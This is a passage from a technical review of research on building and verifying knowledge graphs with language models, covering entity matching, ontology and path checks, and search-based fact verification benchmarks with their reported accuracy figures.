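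The tests may somewhat underestimate the rate of false splits. A perfect score on 100 pairs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and checking pairs is a lenient test for very common names. If one of the 309 faculties of law were in the graph twice, only one of the 47,586 possible pairs would be a duplicate. The search for duplicates among similar names covers only names with similar embeddings, so it could miss a pair like "New York City" and "the Big Apple". It did find separate entries for "Etiopía / Plaza de la Transparencia" and "Plaza Etiopía", which are the same square in Mexico City.

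To test the second match, the researchers built a smaller graph of 2.3 million triples without it. They took 100 names that should have matched an existing entity. All 100 did, but in 22% of cases the graph contained further duplicates that earlier decisions had failed to merge. In the full graph, 5% of entities had a duplicate. The second match very likely accounts for much of the difference, but the samples aren't quite comparable. The 22% comes from entities that a triple had just mentioned. Such entities tend to be mentioned often, and each mention is another chance to create a duplicate. The 5% comes from entities picked at random, and more than half of the entities in the full graph occur only once.

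They also took 100 names that should have become new entities, and the one-round version wrongly merged five of them. The paper suggests that the second match could have caught these. It's hard to see how, because the second match only receives names that the first has labelled new. The second match helps prevent false splits, but a false merge in the first round stays in the graph.

The comparison was with string matching, so the fall in eurozone members from 365 to 30 reflects the whole method, not just the second match. The researchers attribute the nine remaining extra members to the difficulty of distinguishing countries from their governments. Better matching won't settle whether France and the French government are one entity or two, because that depends on how one models the world.

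Relations also need matching, because a stored fact will look new if the graph uses "locatedIn" and the candidate uses "isLocatedIn". GPTKB 2.0 matches relations in a single round, and 89% of sampled merges and 91% of sampled splits were correct. It still has 207,633 relations. Many are distinct but oddly specific, such as "distanceToDresden", so two statements of the same fact are less likely to have the same form.

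### Matching images to entities

A vision-language model can use a picture to decide which entity a name refers to. *KGMEL* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) matches names in sentences that come with an image to entities in Wikidata. GPT-4o-mini first writes triples about the named thing. In one example, the fact that a person appeared in *Thunderstruck* comes from the text, and the fact that he is a basketball player comes from the picture. The system then combines embeddings of the text, image and triples to retrieve 16 likely entities. It discards the candidates' Wikidata triples that have little to do with the generated ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo uses the rest to choose an entity. The system uses the generated triples only to identify the entity and doesn't add them to the graph.

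The method picked the right entity 88%, 85% and 91% of the time on three test sets, compared with 74%, 85% and 89% for the best earlier systems. The generated triples contributed fairly little to the retrieval step. Removing them lowered the share of names with the right entity in first place by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while removing images lowered it by 5.5 points. The language model's final choice added 3 to 9 points.

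Recognising an entity from a picture without being given its name is much harder. The OVEN benchmark pairs images with questions, such as "what is the model of this aircraft?", whose answers are Wikidata entities. Many systems generate a name and then search for it, which brings back the problem of ambiguous names, such as "Mercury" for both the planet and the metal. Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild*, avoid this with KnowCoL, which compares the image and question directly with each entity's description and pictures. They also trained it on Wikidata relations so that related entities have similar embeddings.

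| System | Parameters | Correct, entities seen in training | Correct, unseen entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowCoL, largest version | 2 billion | 41.8% | 36.1% |
| KnowCoL, smallest version | 0.4 billion | 34.3% | 29.1% |
| Auto-VER-14B (2024) | 14 billion | 65.0% | 18.6% |
| PaLI-17B (2023) | 17 billion | 28.3% | 11.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the smallest version of KnowCoL improves accuracy on unseen entities by 10.5%, meaning 10.5 percentage points, from 18.6% to 29.1%. Even the largest version is wrong on almost two thirds of unseen entities, and Auto-VER is far more accurate on entities seen in training. The comparison may also favour KnowCoL, because it chooses from about 30,000 entities, whereas *M³-VQA* (2026) reports that OVEN's labels cover Wikipedia's 6 million entities. The figures for the older systems come from earlier papers, and any of them that searched the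 full set had a harder task.

"Unseen" here means that the entity wasn't in the training images. It is still in Wikidata, and KnowCoL has its description, so none of these results measure whether a system can tell that a picture shows something with no entry. KnowCoL always returns the nearest entity, and the KGMEL prompt has no "none" option. In a pipeline looking for new entities, both would merge every new thing into an existing entity unless another step prevented it.

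### False merges against false splits

A false merge can turn a true statement into a false one. GPT-5.1 generated the statement that Eleonora Gonzaga had influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a 16th-century duke of Urbino. The name referred to his mother, but the matching step linked it to a different Eleonora Gonzaga, who married Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. The graph now lists this woman, who lived a century later, as an influence on the duke. A verifier given only the two names would have no basis for rejecting the statement.

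If the merged entity was new, the pipeline also loses the facts it would have collected about that entity. GPTKB 2.0 has an average of 38 triples per entity and prompts the model for them only after an entity has its own entry. The wrong alias stays in the graph, which makes the same mistake more likely when the name appears again.

A false split does less harm to any single fact than a false merge. Both entries can be accurate, and someone who notices the duplicate can combine them without losing anything, whereas undoing a false merge requires working out which entity each fact belongs to. But false splits distort the count of new knowledge. The pipeline asks the model about the same entity again, and because the duplicate has a new identifier, about 38 triples that may already be in the graph look new.

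False splits can also be numerous, because most names that a model produces refer to things already in the graph. By the time GPTKB 2.0 had explored 500,000 entities, it had merged 5.8 million mentions into existing entities and created 1.4 million new ones. If it had failed to match 1% of those merged mentions, it could have created as many as 58,000 duplicates, or 4% of the entities.

Human review is better at catching false splits than false merges. People who check every entity the pipeline proposes as new will see the duplicates and can reject them, though this takes time. They won't see the false merges, because the pipeline has already filed those names under existing entities. A pipeline with reviewers can therefore be set to answer "none" more readily. False splits matter more in a pipeline that adds entities automatically or reports how many new ones it has found.

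The same applies to comparisons between graphs. The finding that 36.8% of sampled GPTKB 2.0 entities are missing from Wikidata depends on recognising the entities that Wikidata does have, sometimes under another name. If the comparison missed one in twenty of those matches, the true share of missing entities would be about 33.5%.

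## Experiments on checks that use the graph's own facts and rules

Once a candidate's names have identifiers, a program can compare the candidate with the rest of the graph. The simplest comparison is to look up the triple itself. For example, the triple (*Olympia*, creator, Édouard Manet) passes because Wikidata contains it.

A program can also look for other facts that connect the same two entities. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with family relations. If the graph records that Mia is Sam's sister, a proposal that Sam is Mia's parent is probably wrong, because the graph already relates them in a different way. Connecting facts can also support a proposal. If the graph also records that Tom is Mia's father, a proposal that Tom is Sam's father is probably right.

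The third check tests the candidate against the ontology. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) gives the example of a birth date for Dublin. Two rules together exclude it: anything with a birth date is a person, and no city is a person. Other rules restrict values, for example to whole numbers, or allow only one value per entity, so a second birth date counts as an error.

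### Accepting only what the graph confirms

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, used strict lookup to build a graph called FACTPROP. They wanted to know how training a model on one changed fact damages its knowledge of others, so they needed a large set of connected facts that were certainly true. They began with a few triples such as (Minecraft, DevelopedByPrimary, Mojang Studios). A DeepSeek model proposed more triples about the entities found so far, and a program discarded any it couldn't confirm in Wikidata. The finished graph has 432,562 triples, 100,015 entities and 39 relations. They left out relations such as HasChild, where a model could give a correct answer that differs from the stored one.

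This design suits their purpose, but it can't add anything to Wikidata. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, with 72 known facts, 18 new facts and 10 errors, strict lookup would keep the 72 and discard the other 28. The paper doesn't report how many of DeepSeek's proposals the program discarded, and that number alone wouldn't show how many were true.

Strict lookup also depends on entity matching. When the researchers later compared the popularity of their entities with Wikipedia page views, they had Wikidata identifiers for only 59,932 of the 100,015 entities. The paper doesn't explain how the program confirmed triples about the rest. If it compared names, it may have matched some triples to the wrong entity.

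### Language models as readers of stored facts

Simple lookup doesn't work for a claim written as an ordinary sentence or one that combines several facts. FactKG, a benchmark from 2023, has 108,675 such claims about entities in DBpedia, and a program has to decide whether the graph supports or refutes each one. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) compared several kinds of program on FactKG. The evidence for each claim was every triple that includes an entity named in the claim, an average of more than 50 triples.

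| Method | Test claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 29 hand-made features of the graph | 9,041 | 66.5% |
| Graph neural networks (two versions) | 9,041 | 69.6% and 69.7% |
| BERT, reading the triples as text | 9,041 | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, claim only | 300 | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, claim and triples | 300 | 84.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, claim only | 300 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, claim and triples | 300 | 84.0% |

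The hand-made symbolic features count things such as how many of the claim's entities appear in the triples and how many disconnected pieces the triples form. Graph neural networks pass information along the links between entities. Both did badly on claims containing a negation, where the features were right 41% of the time and the networks about 50%. The researchers suggest that the networks have trouble representing a missing link because they work along existing ones. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reads the claim and the triples together and can compare them word by word. It classified about 92% of negated claims correctly.

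BERT was trained on 86,367 claims made in the same way as the test claims, while the two GPT models were given only ten worked examples, so BERT's lead doesn't mean that it is the better fact-checker. The 300 claims were also a separate selection, balanced across types of reasoning. It is fairer to compare each GPT model with and without the triples, which added 12.7 points for one and 9.3 for the other.

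*DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches 88.1% accuracy on the full test set without any training on FactKG. It uses Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, to generate arguments for and against each claim and to fetch more triples when neither side is clearly stronger. The best earlier method of its kind, in which GPT-4o writes a small program to query the graph, scored 86.8%. Removing the two-sided argument lowered accuracy by 25 points because the model accepted too many claims. Accuracy remained lowest, at 77.3%, on claims that require following a chain of several facts.

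These scores apply only to claims that the graph can settle. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that FactKG is a closed-world test because it assumes the evidence is in the graph. GPT-4.1-mini was right about 94% of the refuted claims but only 70% of the supported ones, which Upadhyay and colleagues attribute to absence being easier to detect than presence. A model that treats absence as refutation would also reject true facts that the graph lacks. Systems like these could help a pipeline recognise known facts in unfamiliar wording, but a good FactKG score is no evidence that they can tell a new fact from an error.

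### Paths between medical concepts

Paths can connect two entities even if the graph has no direct link between them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested a path check called FAITH on medical answers written by language models. GPT-4o first splits an answer into triples, such as one stating that dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis. A program then matches the entities to UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships. UMLS lists synonyms and spelling variants, so "haemoptysis" finds "Hemoptysis". Finally, the program finds the shortest path between the two concepts and gives the claim a score:

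score = S / (Σ e^(100·PR) / u + 1/u_last).

S is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the claimed relation. The sum has one term for each concept between the two ends of the path. PR is that concept's PageRank, a measure of how well connected it is, and u measures how closely a relation on the path is associated with the claimed one. If S is 0.8 and every u is 0.5, a direct link scores 0.4, a path through one obscure concept scores about 0.2, and a path through one well-connected concept with a PageRank of 0.01 scores about 0.11. The formula penalises well-connected concepts because they have so many links that a path through them is weak evidence.

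Twenty UK clinicians graded official answers and answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to 16 medical questions. Each clinician graded five answers, and at least two graded each answer. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' grades, the highest of the automatic measures. BLEU, which counts words shared with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.081. The sample was small, with at most 50 different answers. Some of the correlation may come from the general gap in quality between the official answers and those of Llama 3.1, which clinicians ranked lowest.

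FAITH was less accurate at judging individual claims, which a pipeline has to do. For each answer they considered less than fully factual, clinicians marked the most incorrect claim. FAITH found these claims with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. In 84% of cases, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. This could help a person decide what to check first, but it isn't enough to reject claims automatically.

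FAITH also labels a claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score if it can't match one of the entities to UMLS. Claims about invented diseases would therefore not lower an answer's score. When both concepts are in UMLS but the link between them is new, FAITH can score the claim using only indirect paths between them. A newly discovered link between a drug and a disease could therefore get the same score as a false one.

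### How often a path can settle anything

Jwa and colleagues measured how often any path evidence is available. They mainly study question answering, in which a program selects a few facts from a graph for a language model to read, and they tested whether a check could find contradictions among those facts. One version of the check uses hand-written family rules. The other learns from random walks through the graph, by counting which relations the graph stores between the two ends of each kind of path. If the graph never records people joined by a "sister" link as parent and child, this version learns to treat that combination as suspicious.

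When the researchers inserted contradictions, the hand-written rules caught at least 99.8% of them and the learned version caught 83% to 100%, depending on the type. But most of these false facts contradicted an existing path, which gave the check something to compare them with. In ordinary sets of facts selected for two benchmarks of human-written questions, only 451 of 17,881 facts between named entities (2.5%) had a second path between the same entities. Among these, the check flagged 28% of the facts that nobody had shown to be wrong. Its overall rate of false alarms looked low mainly because it couldn't check most facts.

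Errors already in the data were much harder to detect than inserted ones. The researchers assembled denser sets of facts around suspected errors and used language models to compare each one with Wikidata. Among the facts that had a second path, the check flagged every confirmed error but also 99.4% of the correct facts. Its suspicion scores separated the two groups barely better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.52 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With only 25 confirmed errors, the result is imprecise, but it provides no evidence that the high detection rates for inserted contradictions extend to errors already in the data.

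The 2.5% comes from sets that typically had 15 to 20 facts. A pipeline that searches the whole graph would find more second paths. On one benchmark, 93% of the sets of 100 facts contained at least one fact with a second path, compared with 2.6% of the small sets. A search of the whole graph still won't help with a new entity, because nothing else in the graph links to it.

### Rules on real and artificial errors

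Orzechowski and colleagues ran the most detailed test of ontology checks. They checked answers from agents, not triples proposed for a graph. Each agent is a language model that answers a question by writing a database query, running it and reporting the result. A program then compares the query, and the data that match it, with the ontology's rules. The agents' errors are similar to those in candidate triples, such as using a relation on the wrong type of entity or naming the wrong entity, but the error rates may not be exactly the same.

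The main experiment used UniProt, a database of proteins. The other graphs were Rhea, which covers biochemical reactions; a copy of Rhea with its names replaced by meaningless codes; a small corporate graph; and a private graph of nearly a billion triples. Seven models acted as agents: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models. The rules came from three sources. The first was the curated ontology that the graph's publishers provide, used without changes. The second was the data itself, with any pattern that occurs at least five times allowed. The third was Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote rules from a summary of the data, in some versions with the names masked so that it couldn't recall the published ontology.

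The agents answered 210 UniProt questions three times each, which produced 3,383 answers with a query that the program could check. About 15.5% of these were wrong.

| Source of the flags | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Rules derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Rules written by Claude, names masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
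| The agent's own model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |
| Query returned nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |

The curated ontology flagged about 99 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. Flags placed at random would have been right 15.5% of the time, so the ontology did 1.6 percentage points better than chance (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 6.3). In the earlier example of 18 new facts and 10 errors, a verifier with these rates would raise precision from 64% to 65%.

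The curated rules did better when agents made more errors. On 170 human-written UniProt questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right only 12% of the time, and the curated check flagged 34% of its wrong answers and 12% of its correct ones. The check's flags were 8.7 percentage points more likely to identify a wrong answer than random flags were. On the human-written Rhea questions, the same kind of check was no better than chance.

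Rules derived from the data raise fewer false alarms because they can't flag patterns that are already common in the graph. This helps less in a search for new facts. For example, if the graph had no record of an animal with a notable work, these rules would flag the first few that a model proposed. Rules written by language models varied a lot. One set Claude wrote from the unmasked summary flagged 43% of wrong answers but also 24% of correct ones. In a separate test on correct queries, rules written by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, flagged about 60%.

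Flags also affected the final answers, because agents retried each flagged answer once. After flags from the curated ontology, agents corrected 28 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong. The judge found more errors, but retries based on its reasons corrected 40 answers and made 83 right ones wrong.

### Errors that fit the rules

The Dublin example also shows why rules miss so many errors. An agent asked who founded Dublin might write a query that returns the people born there. They are people and Dublin is a place, so every type is correct and the answer passes. A triple naming one of them as the city's founder would pass for the same reason.

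To measure this, Orzechowski and colleagues put artificial errors into correct queries. The curated rules caught 77% of invented identifiers and 55% of swaps between different types. They caught only 3% of swaps between entities of the same type, and none of the errors that changed a query's meaning, such as asking for the largest value instead of the smallest. The data-derived rules caught 6% of the same-type swaps and none of the changes in meaning. Most hallucinated facts probably resemble same-type swaps, such as naming the wrong painter.

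Artificial errors also make checks look better than they are. About 79% of the artificial errors caused the query to return nothing, which anyone would notice without an ontology, but almost all of the agents' own wrong answers came with plausible results. Two annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged. They agreed that 21 followed the wrong chain of relations through the graph and 13 applied the wrong filter or scope. They judged that a check of this kind could have caught almost none of the answers, even with a correct ontology.

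A pipeline can also repair extracted facts until they pass every rule. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a graph about machine-learning models that simulate atoms. A language model extracts the facts, a program lists the rules they break, and another language model repairs them until the program finds no more violations. For example, the entry for a model called AlchemBERT lacked the dataset used in its first stage of training, and the repair model added one after consulting the original sources. This is a good way to find gaps, but the wrong dataset would satisfy a rule that every model must have a training dataset just as well as the right one, so the repair is only as reliable as the model's reading of the source.

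### When the graph or its rules are wrong

All of these checks judge candidates against the graph, but sometimes the candidate is right and the graph is wrong. UniProt's ontology requires one property's values to be decimal numbers, but all 139 of them are whole numbers. Rhea's ontology omits four properties that its data use between 15,032 and 90,295 times each. In the private graph, 94% of triples use an identifier that differs from the ontology's, and the curated check flagged between 56% and 73% of correct answers, depending on the agent. After an expert spent three hours matching the terms, the check flagged even more correct answers, between 70% and 85%. Annotators examined 32 of the curated checks' false alarms from the public graphs and agreed that 17 came from terms missing from the ontology. Another 11 came from treating missing information as false, for instance rejecting an entity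 because nobody had recorded its type.

Wikidata has the same problem on a larger scale. Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, report about 6 million violations of Wikidata's type rules and note that many of the facts involved are valid. For example, (Max, notable work, *The Mask*) breaks a rule because Max is an animal, and the rule covers humans and the class "animal actor" but not individual animals in general. Errors in the classification can also make the rules accept false facts. A chain of subclass links made every film a kind of "condition", so a rule requiring a condition would have accepted a film. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, also found classification errors and overly general subclass links in the areas they examined.

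Peng and colleagues used three language models to clean up the classification, simplified the rules, and enforced them strictly on about 450 million facts. This removed 7% of the facts. Some of the removed facts are probably true, because a fact also fails the rules when one of its entities is merely missing the right type.

False facts in the graph cause the opposite problem, since lookup confirms them. Jwa and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of the facts from Freebase, an older collaborative graph, that they could compare with Wikidata are wrong, with a range of 0.4% to 3.6%. They also planted false facts in three graphs by replacing part of a fact needed to answer a question. The consistency check caught at most about 2% of these errors, because the program usually selected the false fact without any other fact that contradicted it. Depending on the benchmark, 41% to 98% of the affected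 questions ended in a wrong answer that no check had flagged.

### Disagreements over what a relation means

A model and a graph can also conflict only because they use a word differently. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic disagreement, as when people argue over whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable. In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) looked for such cases between language models and Wikidata. In July 2024 they gave nine models 250 Wikidata triples, each with the opening of a related Wikipedia article, and asked whether each triple was true. When a model rejected a triple, they used GPT-4o to judge from the model's reasoning whether the disagreement was about the meaning of a term.

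On average, the models rejected 24.6% of the triples, and GPT-4o classified about two fifths of these rejections as disagreements about meaning. Such disagreements made up 9.7% of all judgements, ranging from 4% for GPT-4o itself to 26% for Mistral 7B. For example, Claude 3 Haiku rejected (chocolate, made from material, sugar) because it interpreted the relation as covering only primary ingredients. It also rejected the statement that James II was followed by Mary II, with the explanation that she had replaced him.

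These figures are tentative because no person checked GPT-4o's classifications, the sample was small, and the models are now old. Allen and Groth also warn that some of the supposed disagreements may be ordinary mistakes. The James II case could be one, since Haiku's rationale was that Mary hadn't directly succeeded him, although the article described her as his replacement.

The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. A better source can settle whether a recipe contains sugar, but to settle whether sugar counts as a material, the graph's editors have to define the relation. The pipeline then has to include that definition in the prompts of both the model that proposes facts and the model that checks them. Without a shared definition, the verifier may reject true candidates. A lookup can also miss a known succession if the model proposes "replaced by" and the graph stores only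 "followed by".

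## Experiments on checks that use outside documents

If the graph contains nothing else relevant to a candidate triple, the evidence has to come from outside the graph. Most systems search the web or a collection of documents, then ask a language model whether the passages they find support the triple.

### From a triple to a verdict

Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, follow the triple (Václav Havel, award received, Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize) from start to finish. It was one of 53 Wikidata statements about Havel that lacked a source even though Wikidata's rules require one.

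1. **Search.** The program joins the three names into a query, excludes results that contain the word "Wikipedia", and keeps the first five Google results. For this triple, three were web pages about other winners of the prize and two were PDF reports.
2. **Select passages.** The program splits each page into paragraphs and ignores those with fewer than 100 characters.
3. **Judge.** Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, sees the triple and one paragraph at a time. It chooses between three answers: the paragraph proves the triple directly, the paragraph contains some indication of it, or the triple can't be inferred from it. Only the first answer counts as support.
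4. **Record.** The program saves the supporting paragraph and the model's reason.

The first supporting paragraph came from a LinkedIn post about the 2019 prize, which went to IBM's Watson. The post says Havel had received the same award and names the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute as the organization that gives it. A second page supported the triple. The whole process took about 15 seconds.

This design gives a person a passage to check, whereas a model that names sources from memory may invent them. But a passage can state a fact without being a good source for it. For another of Havel's awards, the Concordia Prize, the supporting passage came from an astrology site's page on his birth chart. If the site copied its list of awards from Wikidata, the passage adds no evidence beyond Wikidata itself.

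Larger systems use a more elaborate search. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) first have a model rewrite the triple as a sentence, because searching for a raw label such as "isMarriedTo" tends to return only the page the triple came from. The model then writes up to ten questions about the sentence. For the Havel triple, one might be "Which awards did Václav Havel receive?" A program searches Google for the sentence and the three most relevant questions, and collects up to 100 results for each. It removes Wikipedia pages if the graph's facts came from Wikipedia, keeps the ten most relevant documents, and cuts them into short overlapping passages for the verifier.

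The passages can support the triple, contradict it or contain nothing about it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) gives its judge these three options and requires the third, "cannot be determined", when passages conflict. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) is stricter about partial support. It instructs the model to accept a claim only if the evidence establishes all of it, and not to discount a conflicting passage because copied passages outnumber it. Many tests of triple checking allow only "true" or "false", so the model has to guess when the passages contain nothing about the triple.

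### Early results, from 2024

Researchers first tested whether a model needed outside evidence at all. In *KGValidator*, Boylan, Mangla and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 150 triples from each of several graphs. On the CoDeX-S set, GPT-3.5 accepted 97% of the true triples and about 90% of the false ones when it relied on memory. With evidence from Wikidata and the web, it still accepted 97% of the true triples but only about 15% of the false ones, which raised its accuracy from 54% to 91%.

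Part of that gain came from an easy lookup, because CoDeX takes its true triples from Wikidata and a search of Wikidata could return the answer itself. GPT-4 had less room to improve, and its accuracy on CoDeX rose from 85% from memory to 89% with the same evidence. On triples from Freebase, it scored 81% from memory, 83% with web search and 76% with Wikipedia and Wikidata. Differences this small could be due to chance in a sample of 150, but Veseli and colleagues also found that search snippets made GPT-3 perform worse when they aimed for high precision.

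Llama 2 70B accepted nearly every triple, with or without evidence. In its explanations, it often mentioned relevant facts from the passages but then made up a justification for agreeing with the triple.

Adam and Kliegr tested the judging step separately on BioRED-Verify, which has 1,719 true statements about correlations between entities such as genes, chemicals and diseases. Each statement is paired with the abstract of the research paper that supports it. They made 1,719 false statements by replacing the object of each one with another of the same type. Llama 3 70B accepted 764 true statements and 107 false ones, for a precision of 88% and a recall of 44%. Recall was low even though the model always had the right document, and failed searches would lower it further in a real pipeline.

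Recall was 58% for positive correlations and 25% for negative ones. For negative correlations between chemicals and diseases, such as a drug that reduces a symptom, it was 13%. The model often missed a relation that the abstract stated, or treated a slightly reworded name as a different thing. The abstract only partly supported most of the false statements that the model accepted. Recall was low partly because the researchers chose to count "some indications" as a rejection.

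### Memory, search and voting in FactCheck

Shami and colleagues built a larger benchmark, FactCheck, from three existing sets of labelled triples. FactBench has 2,800 triples with ten relations, and 54% of the triples are true. Its makers produced the false ones by altering true ones while keeping the types correct. The DBpedia set has 9,344 triples with 1,092 relations. Human annotators judged 85% of these triples true, and the other 15% are real errors from the graph. The YAGO set has 1,386 triples, of which 99% are true.

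The researchers tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one commercial model, GPT-4o mini, all from 2024 or earlier. The models judged each triple using several kinds of prompt, including a direct question, a structured prompt with worked examples, and a prompt with passages from the search described above. The researchers also had the four open models vote. A verdict required three votes, and another model broke ties.

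The table gives F1 for true triples, then F1 for false ones. The second score measures how well the model finds errors by combining the share of rejected triples that are false with the share of false triples that the model rejects.

| Model | FactBench, direct question | FactBench, examples | FactBench, search | DBpedia, direct question | DBpedia, examples | DBpedia, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
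| Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.85 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.63 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.74 / 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.34 | 0.89 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
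| Vote of four, GPT-4o mini breaks ties | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.78 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.38 | 0.80 / 0.39 |

On FactBench, search helped every model with both true and false triples. On DBpedia, it helped every model slightly in finding false triples, but it lowered the score for true triples for three of the five models, compared with their best result from memory.

In DBpedia, 85% of the triples are true, so a program that accepted every triple would score 0.92 for true triples, higher than any model in the table. Mistral comes closest, at 0.89, by accepting about 92% of the true triples and 84% of the false ones. For false triples, a program that rejected everything would score 0.26, and the best result with search was 0.39.

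The scores imply that Gemma 2 accepted about 81% of the true DBpedia triples and 54% of the false ones when asked directly, and about 69% and 36% with search. Search therefore made it better at telling true triples from false ones, but also made it reject more true ones, which raised its total number of errors. With search, it was wrong on 2,960 of the 9,344 triples (32%), while accepting every triple would have been wrong on 15%. This matters less for a stream of new candidates, which probably contains a larger share of errors than DBpedia does.

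On YAGO, no model scored above 0.03 for false triples. The set has only about 14 false triples, and Gemma 2 with search made 207 mistakes, so at least about 190 were rejections of true triples. Shami and colleagues attribute the low scores to a bias towards accepting triples, but these figures from their paper suggest otherwise.

Voting added little to the scores and mainly protects against having picked a bad model. With search, the vote on FactBench got the same scores as Gemma 2 alone, and the choice of model to break ties made almost no difference. The best vote without search, on DBpedia with worked examples, scored 0.40 for false triples, compared with 0.36 for the best single model with the same prompt.

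Majority voting would help more if the models made different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 20% of triples and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 10.4%, compared with 20% if they are all wrong on the same triples. The models in FactCheck tended to get the same triples right and the same ones wrong, especially when they all read the same passages. With search, the four models split evenly on only 6% to 9% of triples, compared with 14% to 26% without it. This agreement doesn't make a verdict more reliable if the models agree because they read the same misleading passage.

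Search was also slow. A direct question took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per triple, while judging with passages took 1.6 to 2.9 seconds, not counting the time to collect the evidence, which the researchers had done in advance. Writing the questions took 9.6 seconds per triple, getting the search results 3.6 seconds and downloading the pages 350 seconds, or about six minutes in all. One machine processing the 13,530 triples one at a time would need about 57 days. A real pipeline could take much less time by downloading fewer pages, since the verifier uses only ten of the roughly 155 that the program collects per triple.

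Shami and colleagues conclude that language models aren't yet stable or reliable enough to validate real graphs, and that neither search nor voting consistently fixes this. The results support that conclusion for small models from 2024. They also show that search works well on FactBench, which has ten relations and artificial errors, but poorly on DBpedia, which has a thousand relations and real errors.

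### Rewriting the query

A single search can fail because documents word the fact differently from the graph. *AgentKGV* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search again. The model first decides whether it can judge the triple from memory. If not, it writes a query from some of the triple's parts. For (Hamlet, written by, Shakespeare), this could be "Hamlet", "Hamlet written by" or "Hamlet author Shakespeare". After reading five documents, it gives a verdict or rewrites the query, for up to eight turns. A second model keeps a running summary of the earlier searches.

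The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models in FactCheck, and trained it in two stages. In the first, it learned from the successful final searches and verdicts of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. In the second, it practised on whole triples and received a reward:

reward = correctness − α × (number of searches after the first).

Correctness is 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −0.5 for an unreadable one. With α = 0.05, a right verdict after three searches earns 0.9. The search penalty discourages the model from searching when it already has enough evidence.

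The main test used triples from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata. The researchers made false triples by replacing the object with the most similar object that occurs with the same relation. Half of the test covers relations with at most ten training examples each, and the other half covers relations absent from training. Each score below is the average of the F1 for true triples and the F1 for false triples.

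| Method | Rare relations | Searches per triple | Unseen relations | Searches per triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.656 | 0 | 0.658 | 0 |
| One search | 0.777 | 1 | 0.791 | 1 |
| IRCoT, an earlier method with repeated searches | 0.834 | 5.39 | 0.828 | 5.58 |
| AgentKGV, untrained | 0.832 | 1.82 | 0.847 | 1.86 |
| AgentKGV, first stage | 0.864 | 3.24 | 0.854 | 3.36 |
| AgentKGV, both stages | 0.871 | 1.63 | 0.863 | 1.80 |

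On rare relations, repeated searching scored 5.5 points higher than a single search, and training added another 3.9. Without training, repeated searching did no better than IRCoT on these relations but needed a third as many searches. The first stage of training increased the number of searches, and most of the fall from 3.24 to 1.63 highlighted in the paper's abstract reverses that increase.

The labels also rest on a version of the closed-world assumption. The researchers excluded any swapped triple that was already in their list of true triples and labeled the rest false. That list may omit some of a film's actors, so some of the "false" triples may be true.

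Heo and colleagues also tested the system on a company's Korean graph, which software had extracted from documents. Human annotators had labelled 337 of its triples true and 114 false, and the false ones were real mistakes. The trained system scored 0.794 for true triples, below the 0.86 that accepting everything would score, and 0.422 for false ones, slightly above the 0.40 that rejecting everything would score. Its average was 0.608.

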